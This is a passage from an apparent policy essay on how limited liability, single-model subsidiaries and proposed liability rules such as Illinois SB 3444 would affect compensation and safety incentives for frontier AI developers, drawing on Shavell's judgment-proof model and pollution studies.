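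The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy developed cancer years later and could not tell which of about 200 manufacturers had made the pills. The court let them sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills.

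Market-share liability fits AI models badly, and many states have rejected it even for drugs. The DES pills were essentially identical, whereas models differ in what they can do and how well they resist misuse, so a model with 40% of the market might account for 1% of the cybercrime. If a court assigned 40% of a $20 billion loss to a single-model subsidiary, the subsidiary would owe $8 billion but could pay only $500 million.

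When several defendants each helped to cause the same harm, a different rule, joint liability, lets the victim collect the full amount from any of them. That defendant must then seek contributions from the others. Many states have limited or abolished joint liability, so a defendant often pays only for the share of the blame that the jury assigns to it.

This could matter a lot to the hospitals with the $20 billion judgment. If a jury assigns half the blame to criminals whom nobody can find, the other half falls on whoever trained and ran the model.

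| Who is liable (illustrative; amounts recovered in $ billion) | Each pays only its own share | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| One company that trained and ran the model (50%) | 10 | 20 |
| Parent (20%) and subsidiary (30%) | 4.5 | 20 |
| Subsidiary only (50%) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If each defendant pays only its own share, the victims lose $5.5 billion of the $6 billion the subsidiary owes because the subsidiary can't pay it, even though the parent is also liable. Joint liability lets the victims recover that money from the parent, but only if they can prove the parent was at least partly at fault.

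The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make all frontier developers involved jointly liable for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. It would apply strict liability, exempt deployers and void contracts that require others to indemnify a frontier developer. Porcaro suggests strict, joint liability for the company hosting a model and the person using it, but notes that courts have traditionally reserved this kind of strict liability for activities that risk physical harm, so data theft might not qualify.

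Strict liability would also spare victims from proving that carelessness caused their losses. Weil favours it partly for that reason, arguing that nobody can trace a harmful act through the inside of a model back to a test that the developer skipped. Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underrates how flexible courts already are. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. A federal appeals court ordered the defendant to pay full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), another appeals court said that if an act was negligent because it increased the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happened, a jury could conclude that the negligence had caused it.

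These decisions make it easier to connect a defendant's carelessness to the harm. They help less if the victim cannot show that the defendant's model was involved, and strict liability would not solve that problem either.

Ramakrishnan also proposes making negligence easier to prove. A jury could infer that the developer had been negligent if its model did something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or plainly violated what people could expect of a safe model. The victim would not need experts to explain what had gone wrong in training. Courts already allow a similar inference about accidents that rarely happen without negligence. The judge could also require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

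The break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify, since a person who did the same would have committed a crime. The inference would also point to the company that trained and tested the model. In a group with single-model subsidiaries, that would usually be the parent. The inference would help the victim less if the model had followed a criminal's instructions, because the victim would then have to argue that a safe model would have refused.

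The EU has already enacted something similar for product claims. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not. The manufacturer can try to disprove either presumption.

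## Does the shield make owners less careful?

Even victims who identify the right company and win in court may collect very little. An owner who knows in advance that they will bear only a small part of a loss has less reason to spend money preventing it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and in theory it can make a catastrophe many times more likely. Evidence from chemical plants and oil wells mostly suggests that owners shielded from losses do take less care, though the effects look smaller than the theory predicts and one of the best-known results is less reliable than it first appears.

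### Shavell's model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out the standard model. An owner chooses how much to spend on care, x. More care lowers the chance of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does harm L. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × L,

which is the cost of care plus the average harm. An owner who had to pay for all the harm would choose the same level. But an owner who can lose at most A will minimise

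x + p(x) × min(L, A),

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

A footnote in Ramakrishnan's article on tort law and AI gives figures that fit this model. A developer's AI system might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The chance is 2% without a safety programme, and the developer can choose between three programmes that lower it. The last column is for a strictly liable developer with $5 billion to lose.

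| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus average harm | Cost plus developer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the developer does best with the basic one, which saves it $190 million on safety and raises the average harm by $1.8 billion.

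The developer's choice of programme depends on how much it can lose. Moving from the basic to the advanced programme costs another $40 million and cuts the risk by half a percentage point, so it pays only if the developer could lose more than $8 billion. By the same arithmetic, an owner under strict liability spends nothing if it can lose less than $1 billion, $10 million if it can lose between $1 billion and $8 billion, $50 million if it can lose between $8 billion and $37.5 billion, and $200 million if it can lose more than that.

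If the $500 billion group from the earlier illustration held the model directly, it would have to pay the whole $200 billion and would choose the comprehensive programme. If a subsidiary owned the weights and $200 million in cash, the group could lose $2.2 billion and would choose the basic programme. If the subsidiary had only a licence and the cash, the group could lose $200 million and would spend nothing. The chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% with the comprehensive programme to 1% with the basic one and 2% with none. These figures are invented and leave out losses that no court imposes, such as customers leaving, but they show how strong the effect could be.

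Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, the owner also has no reason to make it smaller. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release.

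### Launching too readily and insuring too little

Owners with little to lose may also do too many dangerous things. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets building a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. In the AI example, the developer with $5 billion would launch the model if it expected to earn more than $60 million from it. But the launch costs society $2.01 billion on average with the basic programme, so a model worth $100 million to its developer could easily do more harm than good.

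Such an owner has little reason to buy insurance either. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of liability cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. For a subsidiary with $200 million of its own, full cover against a $20 billion judgment would be worse value still, because 99% of the premium would protect other people. (That is also about as much cover as insurers could plausibly sell.)

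### Why negligence can work better

Under strict liability, taking more care makes it less likely that the owner will have to pay. A negligence rule offers a larger reward, because an owner who takes enough care doesn't have to pay even if an accident happens. This can persuade an owner who would otherwise skimp on care.

Suppose a court would treat the advanced programme as reasonable care. If the developer with $5 billion spends $50 million on that programme, it owes nothing after a catastrophe, so its total cost is $50 million. The basic programme would cost it $60 million, including its average loss. It therefore chooses the advanced programme, whereas under strict liability it would have chosen the basic one. Shavell proves more generally that negligence can lead an owner to take proper care even when its assets are less than the harm it might cause, and at a level of assets where strict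 liability would lead it to take too little.

On these figures, negligence liability is too weak an incentive to make this developer adopt the comprehensive programme. Ramakrishnan argues that the incentive would be significant even for that programme, depending on how closely the court's standard of reasonable care tracks the reductions in risk. But the comprehensive programme costs $200 million, while the basic one costs $60 million even if the developer is certain to lose in court. If the court required the comprehensive programme, the developer would still choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. It would comply only if it had at least $30 billion to lose.

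| Most the owner can lose | Strict liability | Negligence, court requires $50 million of care | Negligence, court requires $200 million of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $2.2 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $5 billion | $10 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| $35 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| $200 billion | $200 million | $50 million | $200 million |

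A lenient court would lead the $5 billion developer to take more care than a demanding court would, but it would also let a much richer developer stop at $50 million. The choice of rule makes no difference for either version of the single-model subsidiary (the first two rows). Because the parent decides how much to put into the subsidiary, it can keep the amount low enough that neither rule has much effect.

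Juries don't announce a standard in advance, so a developer can't be sure that its precautions will protect it from liability. The $5 billion developer would pay for the advanced programme only if it thought a jury would then be less than 40% likely to find it negligent. Still, a company's lawyers could argue for good safety tests because they might save the company from bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan points out that the lawyers could not make that argument under strict liability.

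The result also depends on Shavell's assumption that care is effort, which does not use up the money available to victims. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more of it than negligence. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spends on care anyway, so that spending is partly at the victims' expense. But Trout notes that this effect shrinks as accidents become rarer. If the chance of bankruptcy is 1%, $10 million of safety work has an expected cost to the company of $9.9 million.

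Negligence has a different weakness, because a careful developer pays nothing for the harm its precautions fail to prevent. Even with the comprehensive programme, that harm averages $200 million. Weil argues that negligence therefore cannot deter a launch that is dangerous no matter how carefully the developer prepares. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the launch itself as careless, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

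### Pollution after *Bestfoods*

The best natural experiment on parent companies comes from the *Bestfoods* ruling of 1998. Before it, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely could have. Elsewhere, courts generally had to pierce the veil. *Bestfoods* rejected the broader tests, so parents with plants in the regions that had used them gained protection, while little changed elsewhere.

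*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares plants in the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using US government records of toxic emissions for 6,953 parent companies. It mainly compares each plant with others that had the same parent, and with others that emitted the same chemical in the same year. It looks at ground pollution, the main target of the clean-up law.

In the five years after the ruling, ground emissions rose by an estimated 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, compared with plants whose parents had not. The estimate was about 17% for plants with publicly traded parents. Plants without a parent company showed no such rise, which makes it less likely that some other change in those regions caused it.

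Neither output nor employment detectably rose, so the extra pollution did not seem to come from extra production. Plants became 15% to 17% less likely to reduce pollution by changing their production process, for example by modifying equipment. The changes were concentrated in subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, as expected if the parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. Investors may have noticed too, since shares in the parents with the most to gain rose roughly 1% more than others around the Supreme Court hearing, though not around the decision itself.

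However, the rise in emissions disappeared when Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, re-ran one of Akey and Appel's simpler comparisons with a different statistical method. The new estimate was a fall of about 5%, with a margin of error running from a fall of 27% to a rise of 25%.

Akey and Appel analysed the logarithm of emissions. Nearly 85% of their observations were zero, which has no logarithm, so they first added one pound to every figure. As a result, a plant that goes from zero to 10 pounds counts as much as one that goes from 1,000 pounds to about 11,000. Cohn and colleagues used Poisson regression, which estimates changes in the average number of pounds and needs no such adjustment. Both results could be right if more plants started polluting a little while the total hardly changed. But the 5% to 9% estimate is no longer good evidence that the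 total rose.

The finding about production processes is more reliable, because its measure is only whether a plant changed its process and uses no logarithm. It is also closer to what Shavell means by care. Plants made these changes in about 5% of cases, so a drop of 15% to 17% is less than one percentage point. This is evidence that protected parents let their subsidiaries take less care, but the effect is small.

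### Where companies put their dirtiest work

A parent can also respond to limited liability by moving dangerous work into the subsidiaries that shield it best. Lee and Bansal (2024), in *Sweeping it under the rug*, studied about 7,400 sites belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups. The 6% of sites that did heavily polluting work tended to belong to subsidiaries several layers below the parent. Each extra layer was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions, according to a summary by the Strategic Management Society.

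Groups may have put their dirtier plants lower down, so the 39% does not mean that adding a layer makes a given plant 39% dirtier. Lee and Bansal think groups did this to protect the parent. Some of the pattern could have an innocent cause, such as groups buying chemical firms and leaving them as separate companies. But the pattern appeared when the parent had its headquarters in a state with strict environmental rules. When the home state's rules were weak, heavily polluting sites were almost as likely to belong to the parent itself as to a distant subsidiary. That difference is harder to explain by accident. The pattern also resembles what Vuillemey found in shipping, where some groups moved a ship to a different company after inspectors had detained it.

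A developer that behaved like this would create separate companies only for the models it thought most likely to cause a disaster. It might keep a modest customer-service model in the parent company.

Businesses can also hand dangerous work to firms they do not own. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied jobs that expose workers to substances that cause disease many years later. By the time anyone falls ill, a small employer may have closed. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small companies entered risky industries between 1967 and 1980. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found that firms facing such claims did fewer stages of production themselves, and that small firms did more.

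*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, however, found that accidental releases became less frequent and less severe in American states that made polluters strictly liable. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, because they had less to lose, but their number did not necessarily grow. Liability seems to have made companies more careful on the whole, even though some could escape part of it.

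Texas moved in the opposite direction in the early 2000s, when it began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds, financial guarantees that pay out if a producer fails to meet its obligations. Until then, a small producer could go bankrupt and leave its leaking wells to the state. The economist Judson Boomhower reported in 2019 that after the change some producers left the business, mostly small ones with worse environmental records, and pollution fell. Trout cites the study as evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce harm. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can also shut out firms with few assets whose work is worth its risks.

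### What courts can't take

These studies concern pollution that builds up slowly, often where few people are watching. An AI disaster might be on the news within hours, and it would hurt the developer even if no court made it pay damages. Customers might leave, staff might resign and governments might restrict its other models.

Shavell's model includes such losses in A, because the owner cares about everything it could lose. A group worth $500 billion would therefore pay for the comprehensive programme if it expected a disaster to cost it more than $37.5 billion, or 7.5% of its value, even if the victims could collect nothing from it. On this view, the shield barely affects how careful a large developer is, although it still leaves the victims unpaid.

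But part of any fall in a company's value reflects the damages investors expect it to pay, and the shield would remove that part. The rest may be small when the victims aren't customers. In 2005 Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies caught breaking environmental rules lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which suggests damage to their reputations cost them little. Trout concludes from economic theory that companies lose much more in the market for harming customers than for harming other people. A customer who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot can switch to another one, but businesses may keep paying for a model that helped criminals attack a hospital if it still works well for them.

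A frightening enough accident could still damage the developer's reputation, but it would probably damage its rivals' too. Trout compares this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. If the public turns against the whole industry, the careless developer suffers only part of the harm.

Lawsuits can hurt a company's reputation even when they recover little money. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear the publicity from a lawsuit more than the damages. Negligence cases are especially revealing, because the victims' lawyers have to find out what the company knew and which precautions it rejected. Suing a subsidiary could still bring the parent's emails to light. But many American lawyers who represent injured people are paid a share of what they recover, and they would be less willing to spend years suing a company with $500 million to divide among thousands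 of victims.

### Shared staff and old models

A developer's safety team normally works on several models, which lowers the cost of care for each. If the same programme protected four similar models, the comprehensive version would cost $50 million per model instead of $200 million. The owner would then choose the comprehensive version if it could lose at least about $9.4 billion per model, rather than $37.5 billion. Staff would also apply what they learned on one model to the next.

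However, *Bestfoods* gives the parent a reason to leave safety decisions to each subsidiary's own staff, which would mean breaking up the shared team. A parent that kept the team together would be easier to sue and so would have an incentive to be careful. The shield would therefore harm safety most where the parent had done the most to strengthen it.

The shield could also affect some kinds of care more than others. Victims could probably sue a parent company for training a model carelessly, so all the parent's assets would be at risk. Once a subsidiary is running the model, the parent has less to lose if the subsidiary monitors poorly for misuse or is slow to switch the model off, even though the first warning signs may appear during this period.

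The value of future business also shrinks as a model ages. After a year, the model in the earlier illustration has only about $670 million still to earn. Adding the subsidiary's $200 million in cash brings the total to about $870 million, and an owner in the example spends nothing on safety when less than $1 billion is at stake. If the parent has a newer model ready, it may not care much about losing the old one. Relying on the parent's self-interest would then be unwise, especially if thousands of businesses were still using the old model.

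### Racing a rival

Safety tests take time as well as money. If the comprehensive programme delays the launch of a model that brings in $3 billion a year, or $250 million a month, by one month, and the developer permanently loses that month's revenue to a rival, the programme's cost to the developer rises from $200 million to $450 million. The developer would then need to have $100 billion at stake, instead of $37.5 billion, to choose the comprehensive programme over the advanced one. Most of the extra $250 million is no loss to society, because the customers use the rival's model instead.

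Adam Raine's parents allege in their complaint against OpenAI, as Ramakrishnan describes it, that the company moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by one day, squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI had no separate subsidiary for the model, so if the allegations are true, developers can be tempted to race even without the shield.

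The shield could make racing more attractive, because the parent would get most of the benefit of winning through royalties, a higher share price and customers for its next model. If a rushed launch ended in disaster, much of the legal cost would stay in the subsidiary. Trout notes that competition also makes safety research harder to afford, because its cost is largely fixed and each developer has to recover it from fewer sales.

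How executives are paid could matter too. Akey and Appel found that the rise in emissions was concentrated in companies whose executives gained most from a volatile share price. Stock options reward volatility because the holder gains from a large rise in the price but loses no more from a collapse than from a small fall. AI developers often give senior staff much of their pay in shares and options. The emissions figures have the weakness that Cohn and colleagues exposed, but the drop in process changes was concentrated in the same companies.

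The parent's finances may matter most. In Akey and Appel's data, the companies that cut back on care were mainly those already close to financial distress or facing clean-up costs. Such a company needs its cash now and may not survive long enough to benefit from being careful. If AI developers behave similarly, a model subsidiary owned by a start-up that is running out of money would be more worrying than one owned by Alphabet, which has much more to lose.

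## Should owners be shielded from claims by strangers at all?

Limited liability seems to make some parent companies less careful, and it can leave the victims of a disaster with 2.5% of what a court awarded them. Its defenders accept that it has drawbacks but argue that the economy would work much worse without it. Most of their reasons concern people who own a few shares in a large company, but a single-model subsidiary has only one owner, its parent.

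### Why investors have it

*Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) sets out the standard defence of limited liability. If shareholders owed all of a company's debts, someone with $100 of shares in an airline could lose their house after a crash, so they would have to watch the managers closely. They would also have to keep track of the other shareholders' wealth, because the rich ones would end up paying for the poor ones. A share would be worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so it would have no single market price. Taking over a badly run company and replacing its managers would also be riskier for a wealthy buyer.

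Limited liability avoids these problems. It also lets investors safely own small stakes in many companies. Without it, each extra stake would add another risk of losing everything they own. Because such investors can survive one company's failure, managers can take on risky projects that are worthwhile on average, such as developing new products.

Easterbrook and Fischel call the losses of people who never agreed to the risk "a real cost", but they expect insurance to reduce it. Managers can't spread their careers over many companies as investors spread their money, so they want insurance against anything that could bankrupt their employer. However, a bad AI disaster could go uninsured for two reasons that Easterbrook and Fischel concede. Insurers exclude very large losses, and they may not cover risks that could hit many customers at once.

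They also argue that if shareholders should bear more risk, contracts would already make them do so, as when lenders ask the owners of small companies for personal guarantees. This is good evidence about lenders but little evidence about strangers, such as a hospital that criminals attack.

### When the only owner is a parent company

Easterbrook and Fischel say that much of their defence of limited liability does not apply to parent companies. If Alphabet had to pay for a disaster at one of its subsidiaries, someone with $1,000 of Alphabet shares could still lose only $1,000. They could still own shares in other companies, and Alphabet's shares would still trade at one price. Alphabet would also have no need to monitor other shareholders in the subsidiary, because it would be the only one.

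The temptation to take risks is also probably greater. If the subsidiary's managers also work for the parent, they keep those jobs when the subsidiary goes bankrupt, so they have less reason to insure it. The parent can then start another subsidiary with the same managers.

The argument that limited liability encourages worthwhile but risky projects is stronger. Suppose a model would earn $3 billion but has a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. The average harm is $2 billion, so the launch is worthwhile even ignoring what customers gain. But the parent's managers might still refuse if a disaster could cripple the whole group. If the chance is instead 2%, the average harm is $4 billion, and the launch is a bad idea unless customers gain a lot from it. A parent that could lose only $2.2 billion would still go ahead, because its own average loss would be $44 million. Limited liability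 therefore can't encourage the first launch without also encouraging the second.

Easterbrook and Fischel also oppose a rule that would always make parent companies liable. If courts combined the assets of every company in a taxi fleet, they argue, independent firms with one cab would have lower costs because only they could still limit their liability. Business would then move to these firms, which tend to carry less insurance. The law professor Lynn LoPucki replies that this is essentially an argument that neither kind of firm should pay its debts.

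The taxi argument fits AI only partly. Almost anyone can buy a cab, but very few companies can afford to train a frontier model. However, an independent firm with few assets could license a finished model and run it, so a rule that extended liability only to parent companies might encourage developers to use such firms. A developer that had trained the model carelessly could still be liable for its own negligence.

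### Liability in proportion to shares

In 1991, Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that shareholders should owe whatever tort damages their company cannot pay, each in proportion to their shares. In their example, a hotel fire does $200 million more damage than the hotel's company can pay for. Someone with 5% of the shares would owe $10 million. In a partnership, that person could owe the full $200 million if the other owners had no money.

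No shareholder would owe more because others were poor, so shareholders would not need to watch each other, and a share would be worth about the same to everyone. This answers much of Easterbrook and Fischel's defence of limited liability, even for companies with thousands of shareholders.

Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for contract claims. They would also pay lenders and suppliers first from the company's assets, since tort victims could turn to the shareholders. Under this proposal, a developer could still use a separate company for each model to organise its borrowing, but not to avoid paying tort victims.

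A parent that owned all of a single-model subsidiary would owe the full $19.5 billion that the subsidiary couldn't pay. If the parent couldn't pay either, its own shareholders would owe the rest in proportion to their shares. Hansmann and Kraakman thought investors could bear this, because even a catastrophic judgment was unlikely to exceed a listed company's value by more than about five times. At that limit, an investor with $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe $25,000. Damage from AI could exceed that limit. If a $500 billion group did $16 trillion of damage, the same investor would owe about $155,000, more than the whole portfolio.

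Shareholders might try to sell before claims arrived. Under the proposal, liability would fall on whoever held the shares when victims filed claims, when managers learned that claims were very likely, or when the company dissolved without a successor, whichever came first. A developer therefore couldn't escape later claims by closing a retired model's company.

Collecting from thousands of shareholders would be a nuisance, but victims of a single-model subsidiary would usually have only one to pursue, the parent company. California made shareholders liable in a similar way from 1849 to 1931, apparently without seriously harming its industry, though tort claims large enough to reach shareholders seem to have been rare then.

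It would be harder to stop the parent from changing who owned the shares. If it sold 60% of the subsidiary to a partner with no other assets, it would owe only 40% of the unpaid damages, or $7.8 billion. It could also sell the whole subsidiary to what Hansmann and Kraakman call a "high roller", an owner with little else to lose. They cite a 1990 newspaper report about a Texas oil trader who offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, for a fee of at least 20 cents a barrel. He would move to Switzerland to keep his assets away from American courts.

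Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that many people have the money, skill and nerve to own a chemical plant this way. Such owners might be easier to find for an AI company that licenses its model and rents its computers, because it needs less capital. But the computers' owner would probably want someone richer to guarantee the payments.

### Making the controller pay

Mendelson (2002), in *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, would instead hold any shareholder able to control a company liable for all of its unpaid tort debts, because such a shareholder often knows more about the business, can overrule cautious managers and can take more than its share of the benefits. Small shareholders would keep their protection.

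Royalties illustrate the last point. A parent with 40% of a model subsidiary's shares could still collect most of the subsidiary's income through licence royalties. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, the parent would owe 40% of the unpaid damages, but under Mendelson's it would owe all of them if it could control the subsidiary. Mendelson accepts that this might discourage useful activities that nobody will insure, and that nobody has measured the size of that effect. Courts could adopt Mendelson's rule themselves by building on veil piercing.

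*Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki 2026) proposes a similar federal law. It would cover whoever actually controlled the company when it acted wrongly, rather than when the harm occurred, even if they owned no shares. A parent that launched a model carelessly and then sold the subsidiary would still be liable for an attack a year later. Victims could usually claim in one lawsuit instead of thousands.

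In a summary of the article, LoPucki lists AI, cyber-warfare and virus laboratories among the technologies that could cause ever-larger disasters, and predicts that the companies involved will be deliberately set up so that they can't pay for the damage. This describes a single-model subsidiary reasonably well, but it fits Anthropic poorly, because Anthropic is rich and has no separate company for each model.

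Controller liability could also reach beyond the parent. Either version of the rule might make Elon Musk, who controlled both SpaceX and xAI, personally liable for xAI's unpaid tort debts. Anthropic would be a harder case, because its founders' company and a trust each have some control over it. Mendelson's test might cover both. Under LoPucki's, liability would depend on which one actually ran Anthropic, and victims would gain little if it was the trust and the trust had no money.

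*Liabilities of Controlling Shareholders for a Company's Torts* (Lo, 2025) suggests a narrower rule that would cover only injuries and deaths and make controlling shareholders pay only if they were at fault. Patients injured in a cyberattack on a hospital could claim under this rule, but the hospital could not use it to recover its own costs.

All these rules would be harder to enforce against a foreign parent. Hansmann and Kraakman worried that a country could refuse to enforce American judgments against shareholders and become a base for thinly funded companies doing dangerous work elsewhere. LoPucki would require controllers to accept the authority of American courts and would bar those who did not pay from doing business in the United States, and also suggests diplomatic sanctions against countries that protect such controllers.

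A ban would seriously threaten a developer with many American customers. It would matter much less to one that published its model's weights and earned nothing in the United States, even if criminals used the model there. The government might also hesitate to ban a developer whose model thousands of American businesses relied on.

### Sending the bill to Delaware

Verstein (2024), in *Incorporating Responsibility*, would keep shareholders' limited liability and make the state where a company is incorporated pay its unpaid tort debts. Delaware makes about $2 billion a year from incorporating companies, while people elsewhere bear many of the losses those companies cause. If Delaware had to pay for those losses, it might raise its fees or require insurance or annual risk audits. Verstein cites a precedent in space law, under which a country that launches a private company's satellite, or allows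 its launch, must pay if the satellite falls and injures someone.

Verstein calculates that a $1 billion debt would cost each Delaware resident about $1,000. The $19.5 billion in the illustration would cost each resident about $19,000 and use up nearly ten years of the state's income from incorporations. Verstein expects most claims to come from small businesses such as petrol stations, which suit the scheme much better.

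The parent would pay nothing directly, but Delaware could refuse to incorporate a company for a frontier model unless the parent guaranteed the company's debts. The developer might then look for a state more willing to take the risk.

The table shows who would pay the $20 billion judgment under each rule, assuming that victims can't sue the parent for its own negligence and that the parent can pay whatever it owes.

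| Rule (illustrative, $ billion) | Subsidiary and insurer pay | Parent pays | State pays | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 19.5 |
| In proportion to shares, parent owns 100% | 0.5 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| In proportion to shares, parent owns 40% and its partner has no money | 0.5 | 7.8 | 0 | 11.7 |
| Controller liability, parent owns 40% and is in control | 0.5 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
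| State of incorporation pays | 0.5 | 0 | 19.5 | 0 |

### Companies run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose creating more companies, each run by AI agents and owned by identifiable people. Each company could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. It would need a secure digital certificate to take any action. The owners would give this certificate to an AI manager, which could let other agents use it for limited purposes.

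Owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented, and otherwise lose no more than they had invested. That limit would give them a reason to use a single-purpose company, even though doing so would make their agents easier to trace. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to use one voluntarily, and they also discuss legal mandates.

This gives limited liability a different purpose, because the company's assets are supposed to influence the agents as well as the owner. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so it has a reason to avoid paying damages and to be careful about which other agents can use the certificate. Companies that were bad at this would tend to run out of money and disappear.

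The judgment-proof problem would apply to agents too, so such companies would need enough assets to cover the harm they could do. They also wouldn't shield a developer from liability for training the agents carelessly, unless the law separately provided that protection.

### Certified oversight instead of lawsuits

Some proposals would change whether a developer owes anything at all. Limited liability leaves the $20 billion debt in place, so the victims can take the subsidiary's cash, claim on its insurance and look for a way to reach the parent. Under an immunity rule, no liability arises. If the immunity covered the whole group, the liability insurer would have nothing to pay, and the victims could not sue the parent for careless training and would lose the full $20 billion.

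*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes immunity in exchange for oversight. The government would authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. They could still face claims under other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

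Ball would certify whole developers rather than individual models, partly because developers update their models almost every week. A certificate for a single-model subsidiary would not cover the whole developer, because the parent does the training and holds the other models.

The hospitals in the illustration would lose their claim under Ball's scheme, because criminals misused the model. But the scheme might make the attack less likely. In the earlier example, moving from a basic safety programme to a comprehensive one cut the average harm from $2 billion to $200 million. If certifiers required developers to adopt such a programme, the public could be better off than with a right to sue a company that can't pay. The public could lose both the safety and the compensation if developers were able to shop around for a lenient certifier, though Ball includes safeguards against this.

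In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball notes that American law already limits liability for Covid vaccines, rocket launches and social media, among other things. Ball also sketches a system in which AIs would negotiate contracts dividing the risks between a developer and its business customers, and developers that took part would be protected from tort claims. One reader objected that the central question is what a careless developer owes an injured third party with whom it has no contract. Ball does suggest that the contracts could provide compensation for third parties, but accepts that the system probably couldn't cover catastrophic risks on its own.

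### The Illinois bill

Illinois bill SB 3444, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, would have given developers immunity for the largest disasters. Democratic State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land. OpenAI supported the bill. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes Wired's report that several AI policy experts considered it more extreme than bills OpenAI had supported before.

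An Illinois bill would exempt a developer from liability for "critical harms" caused by its frontier model if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and at least $1 billion of property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) also lists the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a critical harm.

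Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, explains that the developer would also have to publish safety and transparency reports. The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios* describes another way to qualify, by giving a federal agency access to the model for research and evaluation and filing a certificate with the state's attorney general. Neither condition would require the developer to set aside money for victims.

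The main effect would be to remove claims for ordinary negligence. A developer would owe nothing for carelessly missing a danger, but might still be liable for recklessness if it knew of a serious danger and ignored it. In the illustration, the subsidiary ignored warnings about its model, so the hospitals' lawyers would probably argue that it was reckless.

The bill's threshold would also create a strange incentive, because causing more harm could save a developer money. A careless developer could owe $900 million for $900 million of property damage but nothing for $2 billion. Limited liability, by contrast, only keeps extra harm from costing the owner more once the company is bankrupt.

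The immunity would protect the developer's own assets, so the developer would not need a separate company to limit its liability for these disasters. But the immunity would probably apply only where Illinois law governed the claim. An Ohio hospital could argue that Ohio law applied to an attack on its computers.

The bill went to the Senate's committee on AI and social media on 18 February, with a deadline later set for 24 April. A week before the deadline, Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic was backing a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and would make them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

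## What conditions could be attached to the shield?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would give developers immunity without requiring them to set any money aside. Congress required more of the nuclear industry in 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act limited what an accident could cost plant owners but required them to show that there would be money for victims. Many owners have since moved their plants into separate companies, so nuclear power is the closest precedent for a company that holds one AI model.

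### Nuclear plants in separate companies

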